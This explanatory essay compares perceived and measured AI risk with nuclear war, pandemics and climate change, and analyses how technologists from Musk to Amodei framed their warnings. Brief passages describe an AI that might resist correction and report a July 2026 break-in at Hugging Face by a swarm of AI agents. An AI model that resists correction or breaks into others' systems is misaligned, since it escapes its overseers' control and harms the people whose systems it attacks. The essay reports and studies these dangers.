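# AI risk compared with other large-scale hazards, and the effect of technologists' warnings

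## How people judge large risks

In August 2017, as North Korea threatened to fire missiles at Guam, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote on Twitter that artificial intelligence (AI) posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". Segarra (2017) noted in *Elon Musk*, a news story for *Fortune*, that Bill Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking had also warned about AI. Claims like Musk's raise the questions of whether the comparison is sound and how it affects the people who hear it.

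A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a nuclear arsenal, a virus or an AI system. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk analysts usually measure risk by multiplying the two. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 0.1% chance of ten million both equal ten thousand expected deaths, so by this measure society should be indifferent between them. Most people are not, as Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) pointed out in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. People also consider whether they chose the exposure, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is, and whether it could kill a great many people at once.

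*Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* splits severity into scope (how many people suffer), magnitude (how badly) and duration (for how long). A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or badly sets back civilisation, though the threshold varies between studies. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, outcomes that are extreme on all three measures. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe on almost any definition, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered.

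Risk perception is people's own judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, as distinct from measured risk. People can judge one hazard to be worse but another to be more likely. German respondents in *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* rated the virus above climate change for its consequences and the feelings it aroused, but rated climate change higher for probability. Which one they would call the "bigger risk" would therefore depend on whether they were thinking of severity or likelihood.

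"A catastrophe caused by AI" can mean at least three things. First, people might misuse AI, for instance to build weapons or attack computer networks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern for 2025–2030, more than chose any other risk. Second, people might lose control of an AI system that pursues goals its makers never intended and resists correction. Specialists disagree about whether this is possible, partly because some think of future AI as a tool and others as an agent with drives of its own. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 41% of the AI experts less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising very capable systems) agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Third, AI might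 worsen another danger, for instance by hurrying decisions in a nuclear crisis, and it is then unclear whether to attribute the deaths to AI or to nuclear war.

### Dread and the unknown

Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied risk perception by asking people to rate hazards on several scales, an approach known as the psychometric paradigm. In one early study, experts, students and the members of two clubs rated thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the harm is delayed. The four groups gave similar average ratings. Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable extreme on every scale.

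Researchers then look for scales whose scores rise and fall together. If the hazards that score high on one scale tend to score high on three others, a single factor can stand in for all four. Slovic's work yielded two such factors. Hazards score high on the first, dread, when people see them as catastrophic, fatal, hard to control and frightening to think about. They score high on the second, how unknown the hazard is, when they seem new, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood both by science and by the people who face them.

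This two-factor map has held up only in part. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on nine such scales. The ratings accounted for about 82% of the variation in how risky people judged each item, but most of that predictive power came from dread. The second factor explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness, which is supposed to mark the unknown, was associated with the first factor at least as closely as with the second. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which covered COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in half the cases. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic needed five factors when 68 students rated 65 items for their danger to nature. The map is still useful for describing a hazard, as long as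 small differences along the "unknown" axis aren't given much weight.

| Hazard | Dread | How unknown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | High | Fairly low | Measurement for dread; inference for the unknown |
| Pandemics | High | Higher than climate change | Measurement, for the coronavirus in April 2020 |
| Climate change | High, slightly below the coronavirus | Lower than the coronavirus | Measurement, from the same survey |
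| AI | High for catastrophe, unclear for AI in general | High | Inference |

The two middle rows have the firmest evidence. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. Respondents saw both as highly threatening and not very controllable. They found the virus slightly more dreadful and thought scientists understood it less well. The difference in perceived scientific understanding may not last or apply to pandemics in general, since the virus was only months old when the survey ran.

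*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier psychometric work in which people intensely dreaded nuclear war but thought it relatively unlikely. People also feel they have little control over it. In *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, the 1,463 respondents gave chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack 12 points out of 100 for controllability, the lowest score of any cause of death listed. Nuclear war would probably rank low on the "unknown" axis, but this is a guess based on the weapons being eighty years old and their immediate effects being well known.

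AI is hard to place among these hazards. It is new, and its specialists disagree in public about what it will do, so it very probably sits at the unknown end of the scale. How much people dread it depends on whether they picture a chatbot or human extinction. Hussain and colleagues included "artificial intelligence" among their 1,004 items, but they finished collecting ratings in October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT, and they analysed the set as a whole. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, avoided the ambiguity by asking people to rate short scenarios, 71 in all, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The 1,110 members of the public saw more risk and less benefit than the 119 academic experts did. Every scenario was about AI, so the results do not show how people rate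 AI compared with a virus or a bomb.

### Memory, numbers and messengers

The availability heuristic, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The news media reinforce this habit by giving disproportionate space to rare and dramatic dangers. Kasperson and colleagues note that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much coverage each cause receives.

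People tend to judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily, which is known as the availability heuristic. Most large hazards have examples that people can remember, such as Hiroshima, the lockdowns of 2020 or a summer of floods. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, which ought to make one feel unlikely. But people can also easily imagine events that have never happened if they have seen or heard them described often and vividly, as AI catastrophes have been in films. Availability could therefore raise or lower the perceived likelihood of an AI catastrophe, and the heuristic alone doesn't determine which.

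People's emotional response does not keep pace with the number of deaths. The step from no deaths to one moves them far more than the step from a million to a million and one, and very large totals blur together. Slovic calls this psychic numbing. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports on three samples of British and American respondents, 2,507 people in all. Participants thought that humanity ought to prevent its own extinction, but they did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. This isn't clear evidence of numbing, because participants may have counted only the immediate deaths, which are similar in the two outcomes. It does suggest that speakers who use "extinction" to mean something incomparably worse than anything else cannot assume their audience will understand it that way.

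Most people will never experience these hazards directly and learn about them from others. Kasperson and colleagues based their account of the social amplification of risk on this fact, and used it to explain why experts and the public so often disagree. The radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant will probably kill no one, yet the accident brought stricter regulation, wider opposition to nuclear power and heavy losses for the plant's owner. Indoor radon and smoking do far more damage, but the public took relatively little interest in either.

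Their explanation borrows from communications theory. News of a danger passes through a chain of "stations" that includes the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the press, activists, opinion leaders and friends. Each station drops part of the signal, interprets the rest, attaches values to it and passes on a new version, so the signal can come out stronger or weaker. People's responses then have further effects that spread outward. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of one contaminated cheese, worldwide consumption of that cheese fell by more than a quarter, and French producers who had been pleased by their rival's trouble also lost sales.

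Kasperson and colleagues write that a message can amplify people's sense of a risk through its volume, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the images its words evoke. The source also matters. People pay attention to an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates, but doubt the impartiality of a press release from the nuclear industry. The head of an AI company who warns about AI fits neither description. He has expertise and a stake in the industry, but he appears to be criticizing his own product, though a cynic would say he is promoting it.

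People can infer more from a comparison than the size of a risk, whether or not the comparison is accurate. In one example from Kasperson and colleagues' paper, a regulator says that a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with other risks. Listeners may conclude that the managers do not care who gets hurt. An alarming comparison presumably signals something else, perhaps that a new and possibly catastrophic danger has appeared. Kasperson and colleagues interpret the first reports of damage to the ozone layer in this way.

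This framework's creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether it could ever predict a public reaction. They also denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, but anyone who says that the public has amplified a danger needs a baseline to measure from. For radon, that baseline is the number of deaths, which epidemiologists can estimate. Specialists have not agreed on a baseline for AI catastrophe, so the framework can describe how a warning spreads but can't settle whether the warning made the danger look bigger than it is. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements amplify awareness of existential risk from AI, a concern which may owe more to expert discussion than to actual incidents. That is plausible, but a danger can be real before it has produced any incidents. There is also little direct evidence on how people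 form their views of AI risk, and *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found a lack of systematic research on the question.

### What a warning can change

A warning can change at least five things in a listener, and one can change without the others, so "Did the warning work?" is too broad a question.

Awareness is whether a person has heard of the danger at all. Salience is a stricter test of how readily the danger comes to mind without prompting. Many people will recognise the idea of an AI catastrophe when an interviewer describes it but never think of it otherwise.

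Another measure is estimated likelihood, the number or word a person gives when asked how probable the harm is. The same set of answers can give quite different impressions depending on which statistic is used. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that when it asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was around 15%.

People who rate a risk as high do not necessarily worry about it. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) draws on a theory in which fear arises when people perceive a serious threat and see no way of coping with it. If they believe they can cope with the threat, they tend to accept the message about it instead. A warning that offers no remedy might therefore frighten people without doing much to persuade them.

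A danger's priority is its rank among everything else that needs money and attention. Even specialists separate priority from severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Judgments of likelihood and priority can also shift by very different amounts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about a book on AI and extinction. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%, while the share who wanted reducing that risk to be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Some of that difference arises because a share of 93% can rise by at most 7 points. But it also means that a person can treat a danger as a priority without thinking it probable,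 and that a measure of one is a poor substitute for a measure of the other.

According to the "worry budget" theory in psychology, people have a limited amount of concern, so a new danger draws it away from old ones. The rival theory holds that concern spreads, because someone who sees the need for collective action on one threat sees it for the next. The survey by Bostrom and colleagues found some support for both. Respondents who had just answered questions about the coronavirus supported an average of 0.61 out of three climate research policies, compared with 1.00 among those who had just answered questions about climate change. Yet people who backed more policies on one threat also tended to back more on the other. The experiment had no group that had heard about neither threat, so it cannot show whether the virus lowered support for climate policy or the climate questions raised it.

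People need more than belief in a danger to support a policy against it. Bostrom and colleagues did find that, for both hazards, people who perceived more threat supported more research spending, even after allowing for politics, age and how well they thought science understood the problem. But this is a correlation, and the policies would require nothing from respondents beyond some tax money. Belief in a catastrophe can also reduce support for preventing it. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*, an account of research on beliefs about the end of the world, people who think the end is in God's hands may be less inclined to back policies against human-caused risks, while those who feel some personal control over it are more willing to accept drastic government action.

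## What technologists have said and what they compared AI with

Technologists, meaning here AI scientists, company heads and investors, have described the danger of AI in four main ways. A ranking claim is that AI is a greater risk than another hazard. A parity claim is that AI belongs in the same class of priority as another hazard, regardless of which is worse. An analogy likens AI to something else, most often the atomic bomb, in a particular respect. A bare probability is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI that mentions no other hazard.

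Not all four statements rank AI against other hazards, though headline writers have often treated them that way. Ranking AI above nuclear war requires being right about both risks, while giving AI a 10% chance of killing everyone requires being right only about AI.

### Ranking claims

Musk made one of the first claims to reach a wide audience that ranked AI against another hazard. On 2 August 2014 he recommended on Twitter *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more intelligent than people. He called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" but asked only that people be "super careful". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and added that this was "increasingly probable". The Ebola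 epidemic in West Africa was the hazard in the news that week, so Musk probably took his comparison from his reading.

The word "potentially" commits Musk only to the view that AI could turn out to be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which he could hold while thinking that it probably won't. The Independent's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'* kept the word in its first sentence but left it out of the headline. Musk left it out too at a festival in Texas in March 2018, when he called AI "far more dangerous than nukes".

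Musk compared AI with North Korea in a tweet on 11 August 2017, during the missile threat to Guam and just after a program built by OpenAI, the AI laboratory he had helped to found, had beaten a professional player at the video game Dota 2. He attached a picture with the caption "In the end the machines will win." According to Live Science (2017), he had urged American state governors a month earlier to regulate AI before it became a grave threat. He repeated the request after the tweet, and Segarra quotes his argument that governments already regulate cars, planes, food and drugs because they endanger the public.

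Musk's tweet comparing the risk from AI with North Korea didn't specify a period or how he was measuring risk, and "North Korea" could mean one missile, a nuclear war or the whole regime. In *We Should Be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is*, Finlay and Cianciolo (2017) replied that a nuclear conflict between North Korea and the United States would kill millions, and that AI would do nothing worse in the short term. They were less sure about the long term. Musk could have agreed with them and still stood by his tweet if he was thinking in decades, but the tweet doesn't make that clear.

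Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, was more careful. He had just left Google's parent company, Alphabet, so that he could talk about the dangers without affecting his employer. On 5 May 2023 he told Reuters that AI could pose a "more urgent" threat to humanity than climate change (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). PetaPixel's *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* (2023) quotes him more fully: he said that AI "might end up" being more urgent, but also that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he called "a huge risk, too".

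A smaller danger can be more urgent than a larger one because it will arrive sooner, or because nobody has worked out what to do about it. Hinton gave the second reason when he said that AI "might" be more urgent than climate change. People know that they should stop burning carbon, he said, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) put that remark in its headline, but also said there that Hinton considered AI a "bigger threat than climate change", leaving out both the "might" and the point about urgency. Hinton wanted people to put far more resources into finding a remedy, and he thought that a pause in AI research was unrealistic.

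The broadest claim on record about how AI ranks against other hazards came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* that he added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." That puts AI above nuclear arsenals, fossil fuels and research on dangerous viruses, though not necessarily above natural pandemics or asteroids, which aren't human activities. Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that the post had been viewed more than 125 million times.

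Coxon qualified this in a CNN interview quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. "Right now there's no risk of extinction", he said. He thought the worst that current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. So he was comparing existing nuclear weapons with future AI systems. That comparison is legitimate, but his ranking depends on a forecast of how quickly AI will improve. He suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

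Two weeks later, on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the United Nations Security Council that AI was "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). This claim ranks AI by importance, which is yet another measure. Amodei could have meant that the danger is greatest, that governments have neglected it, or that they have little time to act. He described the danger itself more mildly, saying that "if managed poorly", AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

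Anthropic had spoken to the Council differently in July 2023, when its co-founder Jack Clark addressed the first Council meeting on AI. Lederer (2023), in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, reported that he said AI systems were prone to "chaotic or unpredictable behavior" and that the world could not rely on a handful of companies to guarantee their safety. He mainly asked for better ways to test AI systems, and Lederer reported no comparison with any other threat.

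Amodei had used similar language in January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagined a national security official reporting the arrival of very powerful AI to a head of state and calling it the most serious national security threat "faced in a century, possibly ever", a phrase SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted in its coverage. He also told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. He evidently did not consider his own ranking an example of doomerism. A ranking can be a sober judgment, but a reader who saw only the quotation would have had trouble telling the two apart.

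### The CAIS statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known claim that AI risk is on a par with other large-scale hazards. The one-sentence statement reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists philosophers, lawyers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists among them. The pandemic scientists' signatures matter more than their fame would suggest, because most AI scientists have no special knowledge of pandemics.

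Both comparisons were topical. The COVID-19 emergency had ended less than four weeks earlier, and on 25 May Russia and Belarus signed an agreement to station Russian nuclear weapons on Belarusian soil. But pandemics and nuclear war are also standard examples of global catastrophe, so the organisers might well have chosen them in any year. They left out climate change, which Hinton had compared AI with earlier that month.

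The sentence commits a signatory to less than many readers assumed. It is about the priority that people should give to reducing a risk, so a signatory could believe that nuclear war is ten times as likely as an AI catastrophe and still sign because both deserve serious effort. The comparison is also uneven, because it puts extinction from AI next to pandemics and nuclear war in general, most of which would leave a great many survivors. A signatory does have to hold two substantial beliefs, that the chance of extinction from AI is too large to ignore and that people can do something to reduce it, but doesn't have to rank AI against the other hazards.

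The headline of CAIS's own press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", made a claim about the size of the risk, which went well beyond the statement the signatories had signed. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, CAIS was the first "station" to strengthen the signal.

The organisers did not ask for any particular law or policy. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It said it wanted to "open up discussion" and make it common knowledge that many experts shared the concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence, and the heads of rival companies probably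 would not have agreed on another about what to do.

### Analogies with nuclear weapons

Many of the speakers who avoid ranking AI against nuclear war still draw analogies between the two. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique published in War on the Rocks in September 2026, describes the comparison as ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika reposted in Russian, Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project. The article also reports that he likens the most powerful AI models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Altman often brings up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, when asked how governments could regulate AI. He did so before a US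 Senate committee in May 2023, where he also asked for an agency to license the most capable models.

Someone who compares AI with another hazard is claiming that the two share a feature, without saying anything about likelihood. The feature varies a good deal. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that the point at which AI improves itself would be "like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". He meant a process that feeds on itself, and he concluded that the world must coordinate to slow down. Amodei's comparison with nuclear material is about who gets hold of the technology, which suggests guarding it, while Altman's is about inspection.

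Other people who compare AI with nuclear weapons want more AI, faster. According to War on the Rocks, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to acquire advanced AI before anyone else. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison alone therefore doesn't show whether a speaker is warning against AI or promoting it.

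Altman told the Security Council in September 2026 that rival countries had sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology", and that this should be one of those times (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Korea Times, 2026). He did not name the technology, but he presumably meant nuclear weapons. If so, his remark was very mild for a nuclear comparison, because it mentioned cooperation between rivals but not the destruction the weapons can cause.

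### Possibilities and bare probabilities

Stephen Hawking's best-known warning does not compare AI with anything. He told the BBC in December 2014, while the Ebola epidemic was still spreading, that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". "Could" applies to any probability from one in a million to near certainty, so Hawking claimed only that the outcome was possible and worth mentioning. Coxon also used "could" in his line about what AI developers believe, and he was reporting other people's beliefs as well as his own.

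One of those people, Evan Hubinger, leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). He replied publicly to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He also said that current models were not an extinction threat, that Anthropic was "trying its best", and that it did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more intelligent than people.

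Hubinger made a more specific claim than almost anyone else in this record. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at 10% or more. The danger surely isn't the same every year, but if it were, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year. He did not mention nuclear war or pandemics, but few people would give either of them a 10% chance of killing everybody by 2036, so his estimate implies a stronger ranking than most explicit comparisons do. Other specialists give very different probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, described the disagreement as one between people who see a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and people who see a chance above 90%.

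### What the speakers asked for

Until 2023, most of these warnings came with modest requests or none. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a narrower request. The Hill reported that they asked the companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to keep staff from speaking publicly about risks.

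In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build such systems safely. More than 50,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety wrote about it in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The organisers did not compare AI with nuclear weapons or any other hazard.

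Employees of the AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI down if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

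The letter doesn't mention extinction, but this doesn't mean the signatories thought extinction unlikely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argued that the drafters left out the full extent of the danger so that people with different views of it could all sign. He approved of this, but Soares, whom he quotes at length, did not. Soares wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge might greatly improve people's commutes. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Speaking to reporters on Capitol Hill the day after the launch, he said he had also discussed the "need" to pace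 AI with White House officials.

Mowshowitz reproduces a tally of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind, together about 4% of the three workforces. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what the typical employee thought, though it is good evidence of what many senior researchers were willing to say in public.

Earlier in July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the attack as one of two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage",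 which would be on the scale of a very bad hurricane season. He expected the potential damage to grow from there, but this forecast is far milder than anything in the CAIS statement, and it is specific enough for people to check.

Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but said this did not mean halting progress. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support.

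Amodei gave a different list at the Security Council eleven days later. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), it consisted of agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification systems, and international reporting of serious incidents. Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that it faced "an unprecedented threat". But he rejected the companies' explanation of why they could not stop by themselves. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports him saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it.

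| Speaker and date | Kind of claim | Compared with | In the news | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Aug 2014 | Ranking, hedged | Nuclear weapons | Ebola | Care |
| Hawking, Dec 2014 | Possibility, no number | Nothing | Ebola | None in the quoted warning |
| Musk, Aug 2017 | Ranking | North Korea | North Korean missiles | Regulation |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Ranking by urgency, hedged | Climate change | End of the COVID-19 emergency | Work on remedies |
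| CAIS signatories, May 2023 | Parity | Pandemics and nuclear war | Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus | Priority, no specific policy |
| Superintelligence statement, Oct 2025 | No comparison | Nothing | Russian nuclear exercise | Conditional prohibition |
| Company employees, July 2026 | No comparison | Nothing | Hugging Face attack | Tools for a later slowdown |
| Coxon, Sept 2026 | Ranking | All other human activities | AI incidents | Coordination, perhaps a temporary ban |
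| Hubinger, Sept 2026 | Bare probability | Nothing | Coxon's resignation | None in the quoted reply |
| Amodei at the UN, Sept 2026 | Ranking by importance | All other security issues | AI incidents and US–China talks | Bioweapons ban, testing, incident reports |

The two most recent collective statements in the table omit the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war that made the CAIS sentence famous. One possible reason is that there were by then examples of danger from AI itself, so the drafters no longer needed to mention nuclear weapons to make the danger seem real. This can't be the whole explanation, since the October 2025 statement came before the attack on Hugging Face, and Coxon and Amodei both made broad claims after it about how AI ranks against other hazards. Perhaps groups avoid comparisons because more people will sign a statement without them.

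### Public dissent

Technologists of similar standing have rejected different parts of these warnings. In July 2017, after Musk called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast that people who drummed up "doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". He disputed both the likelihood of catastrophe and the case for slowing AI down, and he expected AI to save lives by diagnosing diseases and preventing car crashes. The New York Times later covered the quarrel in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). Musk's comparison with North Korea came a few weeks after Zuckerberg's broadcast and looks at least partly like a reply.

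Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the CAIS statement's comparison. He wrote that superhuman AI was "nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks", largely because it did not exist yet. He thought it premature to discuss making such a system safe before anyone had a basic design for one as intelligent as a dog. LeCun's ranking is the opposite of Coxon's, but it also depends on a forecast. If AI is improving slowly, a danger from future systems can be dealt with later. His argument does not require superhuman AI to be harmless, but it weakens as such AI gets closer.

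Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, objected to classing AI as an existential risk. In reply to the same statement, he wrote that when he thought of existential risks he thought of pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would be a key part of the solution to them. He therefore wanted AI development to go faster. However, AI could help with other hazards and still be a hazard itself, much as nuclear reactors produce low-carbon electricity and can also produce material for bombs.

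By 2026 some of the disagreement had shifted to what the remedy should be. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Altman and Amodei. His company had been the victim of the July attack. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", he said. He accepted that AI could be dangerous and concluded that defenders needed wider access to open models, which anyone can download and run. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones came with more restrictions.

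*Out Of Control*, a commentary in the Orlando Sentinel on 1 October 2026, called war between nuclear powers "a far larger threat" than AI. Its writer, who doesn't have LeCun's standing in the field, complained that one blog post by an AI executive could cause front-page alarm while the modernisation of American, Russian and Chinese nuclear arsenals caused almost none. He accepted that AI deserved caution and supported the restraint that Amodei had proposed. He wanted governments to apply the same idea to nuclear weapons, with independent evaluators present whenever they revise their military doctrines.

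## Problems in comparing AI with other hazards

Neither Coxon nor the Orlando Sentinel's commentator gave figures for both sides of the comparison, and few people who rank AI against other hazards do. Trying some figures shows how much a ranking depends on unstated assumptions.

Whether AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", as Musk claimed, depends partly on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that in 2017 there was a 2% chance, within the year, of a war with North Korea that would kill a million people. That makes 20,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that there was a 1% chance that AI would kill all eight billion people within the next hundred years. That makes 80 million expected deaths over the century, or an average of 800,000 a year, which is forty times the figure for the war. Musk's claim would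 then be right, including the word "vastly". But if the chance of extinction was 0.01%, the average would be 8,000 a year, and North Korea would be the greater risk.

The two hazards tie when the chance of extinction over the century is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, and nobody can measure a probability like that. Changing the assumptions about the war doesn't solve this problem. If the war killed ten million people, the hazards would tie at 0.25%, which is still well within the range over which informed people disagree.

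The calculation also assumes that expected deaths are the right measure, that an estimate for a century can be averaged into a yearly figure, and that "North Korea" and "AI" are the same kind of hazard.

### Units, periods and categories

People who agree on the facts about two hazards can still rank them differently because they count different things. Deaths are the simplest unit, but many people who worry about AI count something else. A hazard with a 10% chance of killing 800 million people and one with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion both cause 80 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only extinctions will give the first no weight. Someone who counts humanity's lost prospects, including everyone who might have been born later, will consider the second far worse, unless they doubt that the survivors of the first would ever recover.

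A catastrophe could also ruin humanity's prospects without killing many people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that superintelligence could enable enduring totalitarian rule. A comparison based on deaths might barely register such a regime, even if it damaged humanity's prospects nearly as much as extinction would.

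Official definitions do not specify a unit for measuring harm. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed by the US Congress in 2022 and quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, reserves "existential risk" for human extinction, so the regime Aschenbrenner describes would not qualify. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

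Comparisons also go wrong when the periods differ. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year sounds smaller than a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, but 1% a year amounts to about 63% over a hundred years. Rendall and colleagues call the eventual failure of nuclear deterrence a "statistical near-certainty", and they criticize governments for acting as if deterrence will last forever because it has lasted so far. Their conclusion requires the yearly chance of failure to stay above some minimum, because deterrence might never fail if countries kept reducing that chance quickly enough.

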